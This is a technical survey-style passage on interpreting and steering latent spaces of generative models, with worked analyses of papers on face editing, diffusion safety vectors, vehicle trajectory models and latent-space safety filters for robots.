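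A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images by competing with a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) used classifier normals to edit GAN-generated faces. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes of 512 numbers and scored each face with a separate image classifier for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a linear classifier to the codes of 70 percent of them.

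On the other 30 percent, the five classifiers were right 95.6 to 100 percent of the time. On 480,000 random faces, which include many ambiguous ones, accuracy ranged from 75.3 percent for age to 90.3 percent for pose. For eyeglasses it was 80.1 percent, but glasses were rare in these images, so always answering "no glasses" might have done as well.

Moving codes along the normals changed the faces gradually, at least in the examples shown, but beyond a distance of about 5 from the boundary the result no longer looked like the same person. A standard normal code lies that far from a given boundary less than once in a million draws, so the generator has had almost no training there. This is hard to detect from the code's length, because a typical code in 512 dimensions has length 22.6 and moving it 5 units from the boundary raises that only to about 23.2. In 16 dimensions, by contrast, a step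 of 4 would take a typical code's length outside the range that contains 95 percent of codes.

Shen and colleagues also examined how moving a code to change one attribute affects others. If codes have a standard normal distribution, the correlation between $n_1\cdot z$ and $n_2\cdot z$ equals $n_1\cdot n_2$, the cosine of the angle between the two normals. The cosine was 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.38 for age and eyeglasses. Moving a code one unit towards glasses therefore also moves it 0.52 units towards "male". The attribute scores of the generated faces had similar correlations, at 0.47, 0.42 and 0.35. These correlations partly reflect the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

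To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the unwanted part of the direction,

$$n_1-(n_1\cdot n_2)\,n_2 .$$

By the same linear reasoning, a unit step along the corrected direction has 85 percent of the original direction's effect on glasses and no effect on gender. In their examples, moving along the corrected direction added glasses without changing the person's apparent age or gender.

The correction failed in one latent space of StyleGAN, a later GAN that first converts $z$ into an intermediate code $w$. There the direction for age was almost perpendicular to the direction for glasses, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet ageing a face still added glasses. An engineer therefore can't infer side effects from angles and has to measure them in the decoded output. Pace may also be the reason a crossing is dangerous, in which case subtracting the pace direction from the danger direction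 would remove the effect that the engineer wants to study.

In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen and colleagues searched for directions without using labels. Since standard normal codes have no direction of largest variance, they applied PCA to StyleGAN's intermediate code $w$ instead. BigGAN has no intermediate code, so they applied PCA to the activations of an early layer. They then used linear regression to find the matching directions in $z$, as *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes. One component that turned the head also changed identity and gender expression, but applying it only in the first three layers produced a relatively pure rotation. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, and that independent component analysis, which looks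 for statistically independent directions, separates them better.

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), Voynov and Babenko trained a set of directions jointly with a second network. They generated pairs of images, one from $z$ and one from $z$ shifted along a direction chosen at random from the set, and the second network was trained to identify the direction from the two images. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022), which applies the method to medical images, explains that joint training favours directions whose effects are distinct from each other and similar in all images. The directions need not be perpendicular, unlike principal components.

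Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it gradually over many steps. The network that does this, a U-Net, compresses the image to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and expands it again. The bottleneck's activations $h$ form h-space. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier method, Asyrp, changing $h$ during the early steps can alter the meaning of the image, and scaling the change scales the effect.

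Zhang and colleagues' first attempt to adapt Voynov and Babenko's method to h-space failed. On handwritten digits, the model learned to turn every image into a fixed, meaningless pattern, because such patterns are easy to tell apart. A penalty on the difference between the original and shifted images did not prevent this. Distinctness and realism needed separate checks, so the researchers added a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish shifted images from ordinary ones, and penalised shifts it could detect.

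*NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) finds directions for Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image diffusion model, from about 100 unlabelled images per subject. Each direction is trained to change the model's noise estimates in similar ways across images, and differently from other directions. Learning 100 directions for faces took about seven hours on one graphics processor. People named the directions after training, so a direction for a particular hazard may not be among them.

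### Vectors that suppress inappropriate images

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, start from the concept instead. To find a vector for "female", they proceed as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 images with a prompt such as "a photo of a woman".
2. Add noise to these images and have the frozen model remove it, but with the prompt "a photo of a person".
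3. Add a vector $c$ to the bottleneck activations at every step, and adjust $c$ by gradient descent to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

The shortened prompt no longer mentions the person's gender, so the vector has to supply that information. The method needs no human labels because the model generates its own examples. The researchers then add the vector $c$ to $h$ while generating new images.

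For safety, they learned vectors for the absence of a concept. They generated images with a negative prompt, which steers the model away from a word such as "sexual", and then trained the vector to reproduce those images without the negative prompt. Learning a vector for sexual content and subtracting it was less effective. A direction that adds a concept doesn't necessarily remove it when reversed, so it's risky to treat such a vector as an axis from safe to unsafe images.

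Li and colleagues tested the sum of two vectors, "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence", on the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark, with five images per prompt. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. They also combined the vectors with SLD, which steers generation away from unsafe text concepts, and ESD, which retrains the model's weights to erase those concepts.

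| Share of images flagged | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| with the vectors | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| SLD | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| SLD with the vectors | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ESD | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| ESD with the vectors | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The vectors alone reduced flagged images by about a third, while SLD alone halved them. More usefully, the vectors mostly added to the effect of the other methods. The reduction also extended to subjects without a dedicated vector, such as harassment, where the share of flagged images fell from 0.34 to 0.18.

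The side effects on ordinary images were modest. For captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the generated images' difference from real ones (measured by FID) rose from 14.09 to 15.98, and their agreement with the captions fell from 31.33 to 31.03. Vectors for vaguer concepts such as "hate" improved safety further but damaged image quality more, so the researchers left them out. The COCO figures don't measure what happens to the harmless parts of an image when the prompt is unsafe.

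The evidence for a graded response is a set of example images that change smoothly as the vector's strength rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A plot of how many images are flagged at each strength would be stronger evidence. The main comparisons are with other safety methods, not with random vectors of the same length, which might also reduce flagged content by making images less detailed. The gender results partly answer this objection, because random disturbance is unlikely to produce a chosen gender on demand. For 36 professions, adding the "male" or "female" vector with equal probability reduced the average imbalance from 0.68 (a split of 84 to 16) to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is a single gender. The vectors came from prompts about a "person", so their effect carried over to professions that were not in those prompts.

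### Vehicle paths with designed and discovered axes

With trajectories, an engineer can give an axis its meaning by design. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, replaced the neural decoder with a formula. Their encoder observes a car on a motorway and up to eight neighbours for three seconds, and returns three latent numbers. The decoder computes the car's position over the next five seconds as

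$$\hat x(t)=v_0t+\tfrac12 z_1t^2,\qquad \hat y(t)=z_2\big[s(\mu(t-2.5))-s(-2.5\mu)\big],$$

where $v_0$ is the current speed, $s(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ is an S-shaped curve, and $\mu=e^{z_3}$ sets its steepness. The first coordinate is therefore acceleration, and the second sets the size and direction of a sideways movement.

The formula gives the result of moving along each axis. Raising $z_1$ by 1 puts the car 12.5 metres further forward after five seconds and doesn't affect its sideways position. The other two axes interact, so even in a designed latent space, no single coordinate determines how far the car moves sideways. With $z_2=3.5$, the car moves 3.45 metres sideways, about a lane's width, when $\mu=2$, but only 1.06 metres when $\mu=0.25$.

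Making the model interpretable reduced its accuracy only slightly. For both this model and an ordinary variational autoencoder with the same encoder, 95 percent of sideways errors were below about 2.85 metres, which is most of a lane's width. The ordinary model was slightly more accurate, but it had seven times as many adjustable parameters. When Neumeier and colleagues used thresholds on the latent numbers to predict lane changes, they were right about 76 percent of the time. Each axis has a guaranteed meaning, but the encoder can still output the wrong value for it.

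A fixed formula also limits which dangers the model can represent. It cannot represent a car that swerves and returns to its lane, because the S-curve only goes one way. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 3.75 seconds, but the formula then makes it move backwards. Neumeier and colleagues suggest rejecting forecasts whose latent values lie outside the usual range, such as $|z_2|\ge 8$. A similar limit on acceleration, set from ordinary driving, might reject an accurate forecast of an emergency stop.

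In their AAAI 2026 student abstract, *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner combine a designed axis with one that acquired its meaning in training. Their autoencoder encodes about 44,600 recorded motorway scenarios of six kinds, such as a car cutting in from the left. They reserved the first coordinate, $z_0$, for the kind of scenario by giving each kind its own prior mean and penalising codes that deviated from it. A separate classifier disagreed with the intended kind in at most 2 percent of cases. The kinds are separated along $z_0$, which confirms that this part of the training worked.

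More surprisingly, $z_6$ came to track the car's forward speed, although nothing in the training loss assigned it that role. The evidence is that the distribution of generated speeds closely matches the real one, but this could also happen if speed depended on several coordinates or on a mixture of them. Sweeping $z_6$ with every other coordinate fixed would show how much of the speed it controls and what else it changes. The sweep would need repeating after retraining, since the axes have no fixed meaning.

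Speed is also easier to interpret than danger. In both models, a faster car may get closer to the vehicle ahead while moving away from the one behind. An engineer can use a speed axis to generate test cases and compute the cost of each, but the axis doesn't rank them by risk.

### Counterfactual scenes for game-playing agents

A counterfactual is a changed version of a real case with a different outcome. In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) generated counterfactuals to show users what would make an agent's situation more or less risky. They trained a variational autoencoder on recorded scenes and three outcomes: value (the agent's estimate of future reward), confidence, and riskiness. They defined riskiness as the gap between the agent's highest and lowest estimates for its possible actions, so it measures how bad the agent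 expects a mistake to be, not how often accidents happen.

The code $z$ has to reproduce the scene, and a small predictor for each outcome has to recover that outcome from $z$. To raise the riskiness of a scene, the gradient method repeats two steps:

$$z\leftarrow z+\lambda_1\nabla_z\,\mathrm{risk}(z),\qquad z\leftarrow z-\lambda_2\nabla_z\big\|\mathrm{dec}(z)-\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(z)))\big\| .$$

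The second step favours scenes that the autoencoder can encode and decode with little change, which Yeh and colleagues use as a sign of plausibility. The process stops when predicted riskiness has risen by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. They recalculate the direction at each step, so the code can follow a curve. Their alternative method finds the most similar recorded scene with the required outcome and moves in a straight line towards its code until the prediction changes enough.

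They judged the results by similarity to the original scene, plausibility, and validity, which is the share of attempts that changed the outcome as required. On a StarCraft II battle with 600 queries, the gradient method was valid 97 percent of the time. Its scenes differed from the originals by an average of 83 on their measure, compared with 1,746 for the closest suitable recorded scenes. But the generated scenes had an anomaly score of 33.7, compared with 7.5 for recorded scenes. By a threshold set with hand-labelled examples, 46 were anomalous; some contained half-formed units, for example. The plausibility step hardly helped, since 48 were anomalous without it. It worked better for straight-line movement, where it reduced the number of anomalous scenes from 20 to 4.

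The 97 percent is weak evidence that the method works, because the same predictor guided the movement and measured its success. Gradient steps can raise a predictor's output by exploiting its errors, without changing anything relevant to the agent. A stricter test would give the decoded scene to the agent and recompute riskiness from the agent's own action estimates. Yeh and colleagues also did not test whether the counterfactuals help people, which they leave to future work.

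In their most informative comparison, they trained a second autoencoder on scenes alone and fitted the outcome predictors afterwards, as one would fit a probe. These predictors were about as accurate as the original ones, but the gradient method was valid only 81 percent of the time in the new latent space, and 107 of its scenes were anomalous. Predictors can therefore be equally accurate in two latent spaces even though moving through one changes the outcome much less reliably. *Pretty Linear Liars* reports a more severe case, in which interventions along accurate probe directions failed.

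### When a straight line mixes two roads

Interpolation, which moves a code in a straight line towards another real code, looks like a natural way to create near misses. Ding, Xu and Zhao (2019), in *CMTS*, took safe encounters between two vehicles from Argoverse, a driving dataset with road maps, and made artificial collisions by shifting recorded paths so that they met. Given a safe code $z_s$ and a collision code $z_c$, they decode the blend

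$$z_f=\lambda z_s+(1-\lambda)z_c,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

They point out that this works only if the two cases differ in a single attribute. Recorded paths also contain the shape of the road, so blending two paths blends their roads. If the safe case is on a road running east and the collision is on one running north, the halfway code may decode to cars driving north-east, on neither road. The gap between the cars may still shrink smoothly, and the cost rise, as the code approaches the collision. The graded response would then hide the problem, and only a check of side effects or realism would reveal it.

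To fix this, they treat the road as a style that the decoder can replace. They subtract the code's mean and divide by its standard deviation, then scale and shift the result by values that another network computes from a road map. The same blend can then produce a scene on either road, as their examples show. During training, they also decode random blends and penalise the model if encoding the result doesn't return the blended code. This makes the decoded scene reflect the blended code, but doesn't guarantee that vehicles could drive the paths in it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they placed no physical constraints on those paths.

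The average squared error of one path-prediction model fell from 0.048 when trained with the original data to 0.042 with data generated by CMTS. Plotting the smallest distance between the vehicles against $\lambda$, separately for each road, would show whether the blends contain near misses in the right order.

Moving in a straight line between two codes is also riskier in a large latent space. The midpoint of two independent standard normal codes has a typical length of $\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In 16 dimensions this is 2.8, which is still within the usual range for a code. In 500 dimensions it is 15.8, while nearly all codes have lengths between 21 and 24. The decoder may therefore have had little training near the midpoint, even when both endpoints encode real scenes on the same road.

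## Using a latent readout to keep a robot safe

In closed-loop use, a robot acts on the readout, and its actions determine which states the readout judges next. RAP's planner did this in simulation, choosing a car's motion from shifted forecasts. When engineers instead score a probe on recorded drives or decode a shifted code, the results don't affect what the robot does.

A probe's high accuracy on recordings doesn't guarantee that it will keep a robot safe. Suppose a probe is right about 95 percent of recorded states, most of them far from any danger. A robot that brakes only when the probe raises an alarm will spend more of its time just short of the alarm threshold, where the probe is probably less accurate. Its braking may also lead to states that no recording contains. A closed-loop test, in which the robot acts on the probe's output, includes these effects and measures harm directly.

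### Searching for low predictions

Acting on a readout also changes which of its errors matter. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans with the same true cost, and the readout's errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one with the most negative error. The smallest of 100 standard normal draws averages −2.51, so the readout underestimates the chosen plan's cost by about $2.5s$ on average, even though it has no bias for a plan picked at random. The chosen plan looks unusually safe but is no safer than the others. The average underestimate is $1.5s$ with 10 plans and $3.9s$ with 10,000.

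If the true costs also vary between plans, with standard deviation $\tau$ and a Gaussian distribution, the search does some good. On average, the chosen plan's true cost is below the mean by

$$2.51\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}},$$

and its predicted cost is too low by a further $2.51\,s^2/\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$. When $\tau=s$, the two amounts are equal, so only half of the promised improvement is real. Checking the chosen plan with a second readout whose errors are independent of the first would remove the bias.

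A threshold has a similar weakness. If a probe misses 5 percent of dangerous plans and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 dangerous plans will pass is 99.4 percent. The probe tends to make similar errors on similar plans, so the real figure may be lower.

Gradient search can find a readout's errors more efficiently than random steps can, especially in a large latent space. Suppose that the readout's gradient is the true cost gradient $a$ plus an error $e$ of equal length and perpendicular to $a$. A step of length $r$ against the combined gradient lowers the predicted cost by $1.41\,r\|a\|$ but the true cost by only half as much, an error of $0.71\,r\|e\|$. A random step of the same length in 544 dimensions would have a typical error of $r\|e\|/\sqrt{544}$, or $0.043\,r\|e\|$. Testing the readout with random steps would therefore underestimate its error during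 gradient search by a factor of about 16.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter leaves most decisions to another controller, which may be a person or a trained policy, and steps in only when the proposed action looks dangerous. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter on the codes of a world model:

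1. Train a world model on recorded observations and actions, so that it can predict the next code for any proposed action.
2. Train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on labelled observations to return a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures, such as sweets spilled on a table.
3. Learn a value function $V(z)$ that estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure, along with a backup policy that tries to avoid it.
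4. While the robot is running, predict the code that would follow the proposed action. If its value is above a small threshold, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the backup policy's action.

The third step is needed because a classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened, when it is too late to act. The value function satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

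where $z'$ is the predicted code after action $a$. It gives the worst classifier score that the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action. Suppose a state has a score of 0.5, but the best available action leads to a state with value −0.3. The value of the present state is then −0.3, and failure is unavoidable although nothing has gone wrong yet. The minimum also ensures that a later safe state can't make up for a failure on the way.

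Nobody can solve this equation exactly over hundreds of coordinates, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated its solution with reinforcement learning inside the world model. In their first experiment, they started each simulated run from the code of a real observation and stopped it after 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from the training data.

In that experiment, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to steer around a round obstacle. The world model received images and the car's heading, and its codes had 544 numbers. The researchers could calculate the correct answers from the true position and heading. The value function identified safe states with an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a network trained on the true state. The backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect driver could avoid it, and the policy with access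 to the true state did so from 246. Using a learned code therefore reduced performance only slightly in a task where the observations contain everything relevant to safety.

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent, and the remaining 80 percent succeeded. The reduction of eight failures could be partly luck. An alternative filter, which estimated the probability of a future failure, reduced failures to 22 percent with a strict threshold but left 70 percent of runs unfinished.

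The researchers also tested the method on a real arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. The latent codes had 98,304 numbers, 384 for each of 256 image patches. The researchers deliberately trained a poor policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

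The results are good evidence that a robot can use latent codes to reduce harm, but they don't suggest that risk has a single latent direction, because the classifier and the value function are both nonlinear networks.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A value function learned inside a world model is only as reliable as the model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that can enter a dangerous region missing from the training data. The model predicted that a car driving into this region would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on that prediction would learn that driving into the region is safe. The maximum over actions in the value function makes this worse, because it favours actions whose safety the model overestimates.

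Seo and colleagues therefore trained several extra networks to predict the next code, and treated strong disagreement between them as a failure. Each of the $K$ networks returns a Gaussian distribution $f_k$, and their disagreement is

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(f_k),\qquad H(p)=-\ln\int p(z)^2\,dz .$$

The subtraction distinguishes ignorance from ordinary randomness. With one latent coordinate and two networks, suppose that both predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. The outcome is very uncertain, but the networks agree about it, so $u=0$. If they predict means of 0 and 4 with a variance of 1, $u$ is about 0.68, close to its maximum of $\ln 2$. The filter then replaces the classifier score with

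$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. This is negative if the classifier detects a failure or $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on recorded trajectories, which limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions but doesn't guarantee that it detects unfamiliar ones.

The networks evaluate the current code and the action together because a wrong prediction can look ordinary, like the one in which the car jumped to safety. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the disagreement measure identified 95 percent of unsafe states, while a method that checked only whether the code looked familiar identified 56 percent.

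They then compared filters on a simulated task in which an arm removes the middle block of a stack of three, using 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With network disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With variance of the networks' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

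Adding disagreement reduced failures by a third but led to many more interventions. The last filter in the table had a failure rate two percentage points lower, but that difference could be chance, and the filter left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

Failure labels still mattered. A filter trained only on successful demonstrations, which treated anything unfamiliar as a failure, failed in 28 percent of runs. Unfamiliarity was also an imperfect sign of danger for Hydra's navigation robot. The filter can also err in familiar situations, because the world model's predictions may be wrong even where it has plenty of data. In replays of 50 recorded failures on a real arm playing Jenga, the uncertainty-aware filter led to fewer collapses than the original one.

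### Similarity in the raw code

The filters described so far avoid a kind of failure that the engineer specified in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot a picture of what to avoid, such as objects lying in a certain part of a table. The system encodes the picture as $z_c$ and treats a state $z$ as a failure if the cosine similarity between $z$ and $z_c$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, is high enough.

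On the simulated car task, the filter worked badly with the raw 544-dimensional code, classifying 48 percent of unsafe states as safe when averaged over 50 pictures. Agrawal and colleagues then trained a small network, the projector, to convert codes into vectors whose cosine similarity matched how close the car's true positions were. With the projector, the share of unsafe states classified as safe fell to 8 percent. The backup policy avoided the forbidden area from 92 percent of starting states, up from 84 percent.

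The raw code contained enough information to identify most unsafe states. An ordinary latent filter, with a classifier trained on the same kind of code for one fixed obstacle, classified only 4 percent of unsafe states as safe. Cosine similarity did poorly because it uses the whole code, including features unrelated to the car's position. The silhouette score had the same problem in the earlier sixteen-coordinate example. Being close to a known failure in latent space is therefore weak evidence of danger unless someone has checked what the distance measures.

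When the researchers ran the whole filter on projected codes, the car stayed safe from only 50 percent of starting states. The projector keeps the car's position, which is enough to measure how close the car is to the forbidden area, but drops its heading, which the policy needs to steer away. AnySafe works best when the policy and value function receive the full codes and only the similarity measure uses the projector.

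Since similarity is continuous, the user can also choose how much distance to keep. Without retraining the filter, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated thresholds for forbidden areas with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, each with a small extra margin. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively. When a real robot arm swept objects across a table, the objects came closer than the chosen limit less than 2 percent of the time. But the projector needs labels for how similar two states are, and the method assumes that the user's picture resembles the training data.

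### Hazards that the camera cannot see

A projector can't recover a quantity that the latent code doesn't contain. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied this problem with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. An infrared camera measures the wax's temperature, but a colour camera only shows when some of the wax has melted.

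The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials when the filter used both cameras, but in only 3 when the filter was trained and run with the colour camera alone. The colour-only filter's world model often predicted overheating even when the arm raised the pan. If the model predicts failure whether the arm lifts or waits, training does little to favour lifting in the backup policy.

Ordinary accuracy made the colour images look better than they were. A linear probe on their codes was right about 87 percent of the time on whether the wax was too hot, compared with 97 percent for infrared images. Kim and colleagues also estimated the share of the uncertainty about the label that each image removes,

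$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\text{cross-entropy of the probe}}{H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $Y$ is the safety label, $X$ is the image and $H(Y)$ is the label's entropy. This was 0.22 for colour and 0.80 for infrared. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value could also mean that the probe was too weak, but the failures on the real robot suggest that the information really was missing.

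The researchers then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. The probe's estimate for this model's codes was 0.15, no better than before, since training can't add temperature information to a colour image. Yet the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Predicting infrared images had apparently taught the model that lifting the pan cools the wax and waiting heats it.

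The filter with infrared reconstruction still timed its interventions poorly. On a scale where the wax overheats at 0.75, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with both cameras intervened at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The infrared-reconstruction filter kept the robot safe by acting early rather than by reading the temperature. A closed-loop system can therefore succeed by choosing a good action even when the hazard can't be recovered from the latent code.

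In another task, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A probe could detect spilled rice almost perfectly from colour images, but the images didn't show whether the bottle was full until rice spilled. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once.

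Kim and colleagues corrected for this by choosing alarm thresholds from the 50 spills, aiming to miss about 12 percent of them. The camera-only system could then pour only if its predicted probability of failure was below 0.02, and the system with touch could pour if its prediction was below 0.24. Each system spilled rice in 7 of 50 new trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the system with touch poured in 30 of 50 trials and the camera-only system in 9.

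The camera-only system therefore poured at about the same low rate whether the bottle was empty or full. It met its safety target by refusing most requests, and there was little sign that it could distinguish the two cases. Even random scores could have met the target, as with conformal thresholds for probes. The difference between the two systems showed only in the trials with an empty bottle.

### Restricting the latent space to typical safe actions

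Another approach arranges the latent space so that most of it decodes to safe actions. The method in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, called latent safety-prioritised constraints, trains a CVAE on recorded actions and weights each one by

$$\exp\big(\lambda\,[V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a)]\big).$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the estimated future cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_c(s)$ is the estimate for the state itself. With $\lambda=2$, an action expected to cost 1 less than the state's estimate counts about seven times as much as one that matches it, so the decoder learns mostly from low-cost actions. A second encoder then outputs a code that should earn a high reward, with each coordinate kept between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The policy relies on the assumption that codes near the centre decode to typical actions and that typical actions are safe,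 since it never computes a cost from the code.

This policy's average cost stayed within the limit on all 28 simulated driving and robot tasks. FISOR, an earlier method, also stayed within the limits, usually at lower cost, but its average reward on the driving tasks was 0.36, compared with 0.72 for the latent method. A version of the latent method that ignored reward and sampled codes near the centre reached 1.28 times the allowed cost on one task, so central codes are not always safe.

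The assumption could also fail in emergencies. A hard swerve may be the safest action when a child runs into the road, but if swerves like this are rare in the recordings, its code may lie outside the permitted region. The size of that region also needs to be chosen carefully in larger latent spaces, because with $\epsilon$ set to 1 it would contain 47 percent of the standard normal distribution in two dimensions but only 0.2 percent in sixteen. The researchers acknowledge that no theory yet relates $\epsilon$ to cost.

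They do prove a limit on how far the policy's cost can exceed the allowed amount, assuming that the learned policy and the best policy are both close to the CVAE's safe policy. The excess is at most

$$\frac{2C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2/2}\Big),$$

where $C_m$ is the largest cost of one step, $\gamma$ discounts future costs, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ bound the KL divergences between the policies. With $C_m=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and both divergences at 0.01, the bound is about 2,800. The total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative unless the divergences are below roughly 0.00001. The evidence for the method's safety comes from the experiments.

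### Searching only after an alarm

*Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the latent space as it is and checks each plan before the robot carries it out. A frozen world model predicts the codes that would follow the plan, and a small network, the risk head, estimates the danger at each stage. If every estimate is below a threshold, the robot proceeds. Otherwise, the system evaluates 385 alternatives and, of those that pass the same check, chooses the one closest to the original plan. If none passes, it stops the robot or takes the plan with the lowest estimated risk, depending on the settings.

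Deng and colleagues trained the risk head on predicted codes rather than codes of real observations, so it could adapt to the world model's typical errors. They also had to define the "closest" correction carefully. Suppose the original plan moves the robot into a wall at speed $v$. The usual squared distance between this plan and moving along the wall at speed $w$ is $v^2+w^2$, so the closest correction is to stop. Adding a penalty of $(w-v)^2$ for changes of speed makes $w=v/2$ the best choice, with a total of $1.5v^2$ compared with $2v^2$ for stopping, so the robot keeps moving.

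The search made the robot safer on all three navigation and arm-control tasks. Violations fell from 21.5 to 2.3 percent in a two-room task, from 50.0 to 8.6 percent in a maze, and from 84.5 to 37.8 percent for a jointed arm. The share of arm runs that reached the goal without a violation rose from 8.5 to 50.2 percent. A competing method that switches to a recovery mode had a similar share, at 50.5 percent, but fewer violations, at 22.0 percent. Engineers who prioritize avoiding harm might therefore prefer the recovery method for the arm. The new method's gains were smaller on two tasks that involved pushing or moving objects, at 2 and 4 percentage points in difficult cases near the safety boundary.

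For mazes that the model had not seen, Deng and colleagues added a risk map computed from the current image. A probe reads the robot's future position from each predicted code, and the system looks up the danger around that position on the map. In their ablation, this explicit local geometry improved safety in new mazes. In that task, the latent code mainly helps predict where the robot will be, and the image provides much of the information about what is dangerous there.

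The paper also proves that skipping the search when the original plan passes doesn't change what the robot does. A plan that passes is at distance zero from itself, so the search would have chosen it anyway. Skipping the search saved 18 to 70 percent of the controller's computing time. The proof doesn't guarantee safety, because if the risk head misses a danger in the original plan, the robot carries out that plan with or without the search.

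Searching after an alarm also creates more chances for error. If all 385 alternatives were dangerous, and the risk head independently had a 1 percent chance of missing each one, at least one would pass 98 percent of the time. Choosing the closest passing plan avoids one risk of choosing the plan with the lowest predicted risk, which is that it favors plans whose risk the head underestimates most. But the closest plan will often lie just inside the threshold, where even a small underestimate can let a dangerous plan pass.

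### Judging the decoded path

A planner can avoid errors in a learned readout by decoding the latent code into a path and measuring that path directly. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) does this with a model whose codes have at most four numbers. Different codes may produce paths that pass an obstacle on different sides. A training penalty makes distances between codes match distances between paths, so a small change to the code usually changes the path only a little.

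The engineer supplies a function $b$ that is positive at safe positions and negative inside forbidden areas, and a safety buffer $\delta$. For the path with points $y_0(z),\dots,y_H(z)$, the safety margin is

$$m(z)=-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{k=0}^{H}e^{-\beta\,(b(y_k(z))-\delta)} .$$

This is a smooth approximation of the smallest margin along the path, and it is a cost map with the sign reversed. It is never higher than the true smallest margin and at most $\ln(H+1)/\beta$ lower, so the approximation is conservative.

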